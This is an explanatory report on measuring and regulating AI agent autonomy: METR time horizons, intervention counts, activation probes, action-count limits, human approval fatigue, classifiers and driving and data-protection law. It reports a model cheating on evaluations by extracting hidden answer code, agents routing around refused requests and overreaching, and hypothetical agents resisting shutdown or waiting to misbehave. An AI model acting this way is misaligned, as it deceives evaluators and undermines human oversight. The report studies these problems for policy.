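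1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It has the agent attempt each task six times, with no person helping.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

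If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

An agent has a 50% chance of success when the task length *t* equals its horizon *h*. For an 80% chance, the task can be no longer than *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much work a company could safely leave unchecked.

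*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks. It finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a notable kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can still vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

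The time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. METR rejects the common interpretation that it is the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent far less. Repeating a task also doesn't increase the time horizon. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour math problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, and a program that checks a network all year could have a horizon of a few minutes.

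The time horizon therefore measures capability, which may still limit how much harm a misaligned agent could do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it focused on capability because it considered this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

That evaluation also shows how fragile the number has become. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts:

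| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Under a legal threshold of 40 hours, whether the model was permitted would have depended on a scoring decision.

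The tests have also become too easy. METR (2026) warned in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do, and it now considers that set's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do.

METR released an update on November 20 with a new task set that includes much longer tasks. The same day, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

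Models did worse when success was harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results from real workplaces are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

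Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation, but it would be unwise to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can do a week of any office job.

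A measure from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, includes the human. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* human interventions each:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* interventions) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four alone, three with one approval each and one with five approvals, and fails at two. Its score is 40% when *k* is 0, 70% when *k* is 1, and 80% when *k* is 5. The first figure measures what the agent achieves alone, and the increase from there measures how much it gains from human help.

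Kolluri and colleagues designed the measure for agents that must resist hidden instructions in emails, files and web pages. Their software tracks which data is trustworthy and requires approval only if it cannot establish that an action follows a security policy. In their tests, they count how often approval would be necessary and assume that a person would give it.

One of their examples shows that fewer interventions can mean less scrutiny. An agent receives an email listing ten jobs. A person could approve each action, which makes ten interventions, or vouch for the email once and let the agent do all ten jobs. The second method saves time and scores much higher on autonomy, but the person no longer reviews each action, so they won't catch the mistake if the agent misunderstands the seventh job.

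### Reading a model's tendencies from inside

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure how a model tends to behave, whatever its operator permits. They name three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions when it could stop and ask for clarification.
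- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when one fails.

They would read these from the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A "linear probe" multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and returns a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers would find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on scenarios in which agents show more or less of the tendency. Boddy and Joseph would also use the method to change behavior. If *v* is the direction in the model's activity that corresponds to goal persistence, adding a multiple of *v* to *h* should make the model more persistent, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. They imagine a slider for each dimension, which a company could set differently for a research assistant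 and a power station.

The idea builds on a study by Chen and colleagues, who used similar probes to read and alter a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph argue that probes would be harder to fool than tests of a model's output, because a deceptive model might control its output more easily than its internal activity.

They had not tested the proposal. They hypothesize that the probes would work but say the approach still needs validation across different uses and types of agent. It also looks harder than the work it builds on, because a researcher who trains a probe for a user's age can check the answer, while there is no agreed correct value for a model's goal persistence. The training examples would have to come from behavior in constructed scenarios, and a model that recognized those scenarios as tests might behave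 differently elsewhere.

If the probes did work, they would be more directly relevant to power-seeking than the other measures, since an agent that gives up easily has less reason to resist correction. But a high score would not always be bad. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might need high goal persistence to be reliable. However, the obstacles that such an agent tries to overcome could include an engineer who is trying to shut it down.

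### One coding agent on every measure

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on GPT-5.6 Sol inside a sealed container. The agent writes and runs new code, but a programmer must approve every command. Then the programmer gets tired of clicking and turns the approvals off.

| Measure | With approvals | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Control of program flow | Level 5 of 5, or just short of it | Level 5 of 5 |
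| User's role | Low | Level 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Code score for actions | Highest | Highest |
| Code score for human involvement | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy |
| 50% time horizon | About 11 hours by METR's standard method | The same |
| Tasks completed with no intervention | None that need a command | All that it can complete alone |
| Internal tendencies | Unknown | Unknown |

With approvals on, the agent is at or near the top of one scale and close to the bottom of another. It could get two different ratings even on the user-role scale. Feng and colleagues say that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, but their assisted evaluation could put this agent at level 4, since it needs only the user's approvals to succeed.

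The programmer's decision makes the agent more autonomous in the ordinary sense, because nobody now checks what it does. Only the user's role, the code score for human involvement and the number of interventions clearly reflect this change. The time horizon stays the same because METR already tests agents without anyone approving their steps. A law that used the time horizon to limit autonomy would treat the agent the same whether or not anyone supervised it.

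### The objection that autonomy has no single scale

Automation specialists had doubts about such scales long before language models. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine could be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy because it thought they focused too much on the computer and too little on how people and computers work together. For example, no single level describes a mission in which a drone flies itself to an area and a person then chooses every target.

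The objection also applies to AI agents. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta treat autonomy as changing from step to step. A fixed checkpoint lowers it at one point in the work. An agent may also pause on its own when it is unsure, so it works alone on easy cases and brings in a person for hard ones. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several ways of finding information is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

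Lassiter and Bent add that autonomy is only one of five dimensions along which systems are more or less agent-like. The others are interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behavior and the ability to stay consistent over time. A single score for how agentic a system is would combine all five.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give each agent one score and regulate it accordingly, but less of one for a rule about particular steps. An inspector can establish whether a person approved a payment without deciding how autonomous the whole system is. Safin and Balta give some help in choosing the steps, because they rank an agent's possible actions partly by how hard they are to undo. A draft that a caseworker can edit ranks below a final submission or a payment. This ranking belongs to the action space and stays the same whoever authorizes the action.

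### What an outside regulator could verify

Control of program flow is probably the easiest property for an outsider to check. An inspector with the software can usually see whether a model can run new code. But any useful coding agent runs new code, so this check would not distinguish many of them. Code inspection gives more detail and works well for open-source agents. For other products, the regulator would need a legal right to see the code, including any tools that customers had added.

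An outsider can measure ability without seeing a model's internals, as METR did when OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol. But under the confidentiality agreement, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

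Other evaluations have relied even more on the developer. In September 2026, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check them. A regulator that could demand evidence would be in a better position than METR, though it would still face the cheating and the shortage of hard tasks.

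Regulators cannot yet use internal probes to measure autonomy. They would need access to the model's internal activity, a validated probe, and some assurance that the company deployed the same model they examined.

The hardest thing to verify is whether a person really supervises the agent. A certifier can confirm that a product asks for approval on the day of the test, but not that customers leave that setting unchanged, and Anthropic's usage study found that experienced users often change it. The best evidence would be the operator's records of which actions people approved, how many they rejected and how long they spent on each, since a reviewer who approves 500 commands in ten minutes is not reading them. Because the operator keeps those records, a regulator would have to require them in advance and audit them for tampering.

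## How a legal limit on autonomy would work

A regulator that can measure autonomy still has to decide how much to allow. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo proposes limiting the number of actions an agent can take in a row without human intervention, and raising that limit only as evidence of safety accumulates. He wants to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, and he presents the scheme as a baseline for others to improve.

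### Why count actions

Osogami accepts that training computation predicts the abilities of most existing language models fairly well. But an agent can gain much of its reasoning ability from the computation it uses while running, for example by searching through many possible plans before picking one. Two agents trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ greatly in ability.

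He also doubts that limiting this running computation would be enough. Researchers know less about how ability grows with it, and the growth depends heavily on the task and the model. It is hard to say where one run ends, because an agent can store its conclusions for another agent to retrieve. An agent that keeps learning can search for a good plan once and then train itself to produce that plan in a single step, so its computation falls while its ability rises. Several people can also run the same agent in parallel. If the search involves chance, more copies make it more likely that one will find a loophole that violates a critical constraint.

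Osogami would regulate an agent's actions because they directly affect the world. Many safety researchers instead label certain states of an agent's environment as unsafe and try to keep the agent out of them. Osogami thinks this is impractical for global catastrophes, because nobody can list the states that lead to one or observe the whole world closely enough to recognize them. But developers know which actions they have given an agent, and the agent can observe its own actions.

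He starts from an action space in which every action, such as searching the web or writing a document, is harmless by itself under normal conditions. Launching a nuclear weapon would never be included. He worries that a capable planner could combine thousands or millions of harmless actions into a catastrophe.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on workplace agents, supports the idea that sequences matter. It points out that access controls can block a category of action but not a sequence. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email can leak the records in two permitted steps. The paper's remedy, unlike Osogami's, would judge each proposed action in light of everything the agent has done so far, however many steps that is.

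### From T − 1 actions to T

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. In its simplest form, his rule allows an agent to take *T* consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If sequences of up to 999 actions meet that standard, agents may take 1,000 actions before a person must step in. If sequences of 1,000 then go well for some period, they can also count as strongly acceptable, and the limit rises to 1,001.

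An appendix explains why he needs two grades of safety. Let *g*(*z*) be the unknown risk score of a sequence *z*, which is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Let *d*(*z*, *z*′) be a measure of how different two sequences are. Osogami assumes that similar sequences have similar scores:

|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z*′)

If a sequence scores −*ε* or lower, every sequence within a distance *ε* of it scores zero or lower and is therefore acceptable. The very safe sequences provide a margin, and each extension uses up some of it.

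The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support a rule based on length alone. If *d* is the difference in length, any two sequences of 1,000 actions are at distance zero, so the assumption implies they are equally risky. Searching the web 1,000 times would be as dangerous as using 1,000 actions to break into a power company. Osogami says length is not a direct proxy for risk, and he mentions richer measures of similarity. He favors length because regulators could apply it to many kinds of agent.

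The simple rule depends on two other assumptions he states: no single action taken from a safe state can cause a catastrophe, and every shorter sequence of actions leaves the world in a safe state. He says only empirical study can confirm them.

### What a developer would file

Developers or deployers would submit three items to a regulator:

1. Action space: the actions the agent may take autonomously.
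2. Autonomy limit: the longest sequence it may carry out before a human must intervene, with an explanation of how the developer measures length.
3. Safety evidence: data from past use, validation tests and other evaluations showing that shorter sequences are safe.

The regulator would then decide whether to permit deployment. An agent that controls physical equipment would have a different action space and limit from one that makes videos. An agent could count its own actions and, at the limit, either shut down or consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Developers and deployers who broke the rules would face penalties.

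The second item depends on what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible outside effects, such as calls to other software, and not internal reasoning. But a coding agent can write a script of thousands of operations and run it with one command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, which can hide any code. A developer could therefore let an agent do more within the limit by bundling many steps into each action.

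Osogami answers that an agent is unfit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each action is safe. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most agents that can run arbitrary code, regardless of how many steps they take. The restriction on action space would then provide much of the protection that he attributes to the autonomy limit.

Letting the agent do the counting is also risky if regulators distrust the agent. The software around the model could count more reliably, but that software often belongs to the customer. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into a single session, so the company that supplies the model could not enforce the limit alone.

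Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A legal limit of 10 actions per instruction would interrupt a lot of ordinary programming. A limit of 100 would rarely do so, but neither number has any known connection to catastrophe.

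### Testing the rule with numbers

Suppose an agent has only 20 possible actions. The number of different sequences of *T* actions is 20 multiplied by itself *T* times.

| Actions in sequence | Possible sequences | Share that a million tests could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | All |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 31% |
| 10 | 10.24 trillion | About 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | About 10²⁶ | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

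At ten seconds per test, checking every ten-step sequence one after another would take more than three million years. A real agent also has far more than 20 actions, because each different web address, message or command counts as a separate action. Even a very large sample would leave nearly all the sequences untested, so sampling cannot show that they are all safe.

Osogami asks for sufficient evidence, which need not mean testing everything. Agents don't choose actions at random, so a good record on ordinary tasks is some evidence of safety, but it gives weak assurance about rare disasters. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the catastrophe rate is below about 3/*n* per run. After a million clean runs, the true rate could still be almost three in a million, which would mean almost 30 catastrophes a year for a company that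 ran the agent ten million times a year.

Even that calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. A new model might choose sequences that its predecessor never tried. The evidence therefore applies to one agent doing its usual tasks, while the rule requires evidence about every sequence of a given length by any agent. A cautious regulator would have to lower the limit and start again with each new model.

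### Whether the extensions ever stop

The rule sets no upper limit on *T*. Each successful extension justifies another, and only the time needed to gather evidence slows the process. Osogami intends it to be slow. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take more than 82 years if regulators waited a month before allowing each extra action, but less than three years if they waited a day.

Companies would probably press for bigger steps, and they could cite Osogami's own comparison. He likens the rule to accepting models trained with 10²⁵ operations based on experience with models trained with 10²⁴. If a tenfold increase also counted as a small step for actions, five extensions would take an agent from ten actions to a million.

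Small steps don't guarantee a warning either. If a catastrophe takes 5,000 actions to bring about, the record at 4,999 could look perfect, and regulators would discover the threshold only when an agent crossed it. This is a reasonable way to learn about minor accidents, because people can study and repair them, but the rule is meant to prevent irreversible ones.

Osogami points out that an agent might behave well until a chosen date, which makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent is waiting until January 1, 2028 to misbehave. Every month until then adds to its clean record and regulators keep raising its limit, so it would have more freedom on that date than ever before.

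A limit would still offer some protection, because an agent with a limit of 50 could take only 50 actions after the date before someone had a chance to notice. But the limit would have to stay low however good the agent's record looked, which conflicts with raising it as evidence accumulates. A fixed ceiling would be safer against such an agent, though regulators would have no obvious way to choose the number.

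A limit on each run also doesn't stop a plan from spanning several runs. An agent could save notes at action 50 and pick up the plan when its user starts it again. A thousand copies could also take 50 actions each. Osogami cited stored results and parallel copies as reasons not to limit running computation, but both seem to count against his own measure too.

### A ban on fully autonomous agents

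Mitchell and colleagues would set a fixed limit instead. They argue that developers should not build systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because such systems could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control and that people can reliably override. If this limit became law, it would avoid the problem of endless extensions, because full autonomy would remain illegal whatever the safety record.

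Whether today's coding agents would be illegal depends on how courts read the definition. On a broad reading, any system that writes and runs new code meets it, and coding agents do that routinely. In Anthropic's sample, 56% of Claude Code sessions involved writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code. The ban would then cover one of the most common uses of agents.

The words "beyond predefined constraints" allow a narrower reading that exempts agents that run in a sealed container or need approval for each command. But users can remove many of those constraints. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Customers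 could make a legal product illegal within seconds of buying it, so a ban on development would need a matching ban on use.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, while the agent works for hours without a person approving anything. Such an agent might fall outside the ban because it operates within predefined constraints, even though nobody is supervising its steps. The definition seems to combine containment and supervision, and a legislature would have to decide which to require.

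### Ceilings on a model's tendencies

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring and limiting how strongly a model tends to hold to its preferences, act independently and persist with goals. They suggest that regulators could require tests before deployment and set stricter limits for sensitive industries. Insurers could charge more for systems with high scores, which would reward safer designs. A hard ceiling would also apply to every developer, much like an emission standard.

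Bundling many steps into one command would not evade such a ceiling, because the ceiling doesn't depend on the number of steps. But someone has to choose its level. On Boddy and Joseph's scale, which runs from −1 to 1, one unit corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation in a probe's score on a reference set of scenarios. A limit of 0.5 would therefore mean little without that set, and using a different set could change whether the same model exceeds the limit. Regulators would also need to know at what level a misaligned system becomes dangerous, which nobody has established.

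Enforcement would be hardest for models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behavior) are public. Boddy and Joseph propose keeping a model below its limit by adjusting its internal activity as it runs, but anyone with the weights could run it without the adjustment. Even where the adjustment worked, an agent with little tendency to act independently would often stop to ask for instructions, and somebody would have to answer.

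### What human reviewers catch

All these proposals eventually rely on a person to approve, advise or intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval is mostly a formality unless that person has good enough information, time to study it, the power to intervene and a way to change the outcome.

Review can become a formality even when the reviewer has all of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless, but an experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence.

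A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that approval fatigue is real but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attackers from hijacking the agent with hidden instructions.

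Other evidence is less bleak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, but 12 of the 34 people in that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

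These reviewers may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and more than a third were improper. The testers had to notice one bad command among many ordinary ones. Approving the steps of an agent that almost never does anything catastrophic is more like the testers' job.

Yan also tested whether people could decide in advance by setting rules for categories such as spending and deletion. People who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

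*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with use, and finds that sending that person more actions can reduce safety. The result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, but it is a problem for Osogami's rule. Under a limit of 10, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need 100 approvals, well past the point at which Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. A limit of 100 would require only ten approvals, but the reviewer would have to examine 100 actions for each one.

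Reviewers may also lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the facts needed to judge it. A request to send a file looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that the agent copied confidential records into it an hour earlier.

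*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path when a reviewer refuses a request. The reviewer may then have to recognize and reject several versions of the same bad idea.

Human attention is better used on plans and risky actions than on every *T*th action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans for being unsuitable rather than dangerous, but people do seem to engage more with a plan than with a command. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that run freely until they detect a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action. If *T* were 100, a simple count would let an agent make an irreversible payment at its ninetieth action, then stop it at its hundredth even if that were a web search.

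*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep reviewers alert. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, move people between tasks before they tire, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. A law could require tests with planted errors, and a regulator would learn more from the results than from a record of how often reviewers clicked "approve".

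Anthropic goes further and advises governments not to require approval of every action. In its data, experienced users approve fewer actions individually than new users do but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The company has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but the evidence on fatigue supports its advice.

Replacing tired reviewers with a classifier would be awkward for an autonomy limit, because the agent would become more autonomous, with no person approving its steps, but quite possibly safer. However, in an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to important systems.

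### Counting steps across several agents

If one agent passes its results to another, counting each agent's actions separately would miss what they do together. Osogami would combine the actions into a tree or graph whose links show how the actions depend on each other. A graph of *N* actions would be acceptable once there was enough evidence that all graphs of *N* − 1 actions were strongly acceptable. A company could not evade a limit of 100 actions by having four agents take 50 actions each on the same task.

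The testing problem gets worse, though, when the order in which two agents act matters. If each takes five actions, with 20 options for each action, they have the same 10.24 trillion combinations as one agent taking ten. But there are also 252 ways to interleave their steps, which brings the total to about 2.6 quadrillion.

Counting is feasible when one program coordinates the agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates that program responsible for oversight across the chain. Claude Code's auto mode checks work when the main agent delegates it and again when the results come back. The first check matters because the second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so any task looks authorized. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even with a coordinator, people will struggle to oversee agents that interact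 at superhuman speed.

If the agents have no coordinator, Osogami would have them report their actions to each other. This works only if they know they are collaborating, and he says he has no solution for agents that collaborate implicitly by chance.

Suppose a contractor's agent accidentally publishes a power company's password while sharing code. An unrelated agent, which tests public code for security flaws, finds the password and tries it. A third agent responds to the resulting alarm by restarting the equipment at the wrong moment. Each agent takes fewer than ten actions, and no one has a record of what all three did.

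A regulator could add the three agents' actions together, but then almost every agent that reads or writes on the internet would belong to one enormous graph and exceed any useful limit. If the regulator counted each agent separately, all three would be within the law. The power company could prevent this particular accident by requiring more than a password to log in, whatever limit the agents were under.

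## How existing laws based on autonomy have worked

Several fields already have laws that depend on whether a human is in charge. Most of these laws impose duties based on how autonomous a machine is rather than limiting its autonomy, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an autonomy limit would work. They are better evidence of how companies and armies behave once the law treats supervised and unsupervised machines differently.

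### Cars with and without a driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
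| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The most important legal distinction is between Level 2, where the person must watch the road, and Level 3, where the system does. A car's level depends on how its manufacturer designed the system to be used, so a car that drives for hours without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for constant supervision by a driver.

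California's permit rules start at Level 3. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. It must report collisions within ten days. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when the car breaks a traffic rule.

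Uber tried to stay outside these rules in December 2016, when it began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous because a person was monitoring each one. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there. Federal investigators found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

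Tesla made a similar argument about the cars it sells. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, the company described its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise them. The DMV did not require a permit, even though the software could steer, turn and stop on city streets. Tesla also adapted its staffing to local law when it started a ride service in 2025. Its safety monitors sat in the passenger seat in Austin, but in the driver's seat around San Francisco, where Tesla had a permit only for rides with a human driver.

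A rule that starts at Level 3 relies on Level 2 drivers to supervise their cars. Some drivers hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand, and in 2018 the US road safety regulator ordered one company to stop selling such a device. In 2024, the same regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. It had already partly closed the gap in 2021, when it began requiring companies to report serious crashes at Level 2 as well as at higher levels, though it narrowed that requirement in 2025. In December 2025, California's DMV found that Tesla's marketing had misled customers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

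### Moving liability away from the user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses autonomy to decide who is responsible for the driving. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The person in the driver's seat is then a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if, for example, the car speeds. That protection can end if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in time.

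*An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a 2025 policy brief from the European think tank Interface, says the manufacturer or software developer is directly liable for such offences instead of the user. That slightly overstates the change, since the company answers mainly to a regulator, which can fine it or suspend its authorization. For injuries, an earlier act from 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim first, and the insurer then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

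The Act seems designed to avoid the confusion over Level 2. It has a single threshold instead of several levels, and it makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. But it may discourage manufacturers from crossing the threshold, because a company that sells an excellent system as self-driving takes on responsibility that would stay with the driver if it sold the same system as driver assistance. Nobody knows yet how strong this effect will be, because the government does not plan to implement the Act fully until the second half of 2027.

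Interface proposes a similar approach for AI agents, with five levels based on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the user would bear most of the liability for harm. Responsibility would start to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they would bear more of it at level 5, where users have little control. The levels are meant to help courts decide whether each party took reasonable care, given how much control it had.

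Interface expects this to encourage developers to build better controls, such as approval steps for risky actions, live monitoring and emergency overrides. It could also encourage them to add approval steps that nobody uses properly. Suppose a user who has already clicked through 300 approval requests that day approves another, and the agent deletes a customer's records. If that click puts the agent at level 2, the user is liable for a decision they barely made, and the developer avoids liability because it added an approval button. Courts could prevent this by asking how much control the user had in practice, but they would need evidence about the user's working day as well as the product's design.

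### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as being refused a loan. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

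A company could exploit the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision and saying that a human made it. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Under their guidance, companies cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

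The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision, so neither company seemed to be making a solely automated decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

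This ruling is a good model for handling nominal human involvement because its test is whether the person affects the outcome. Some cases are still hard to judge. If a lender's staff overturn 2% of refusals, they might be inattentive, or the scores might be accurate enough that few refusals should be overturned. A regulator would need to examine individual files or plant errors to find out which.

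The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which makes explicit that a decision still counts as solely automated if a human gives it only a token review. But the Act also allows more kinds of automated decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

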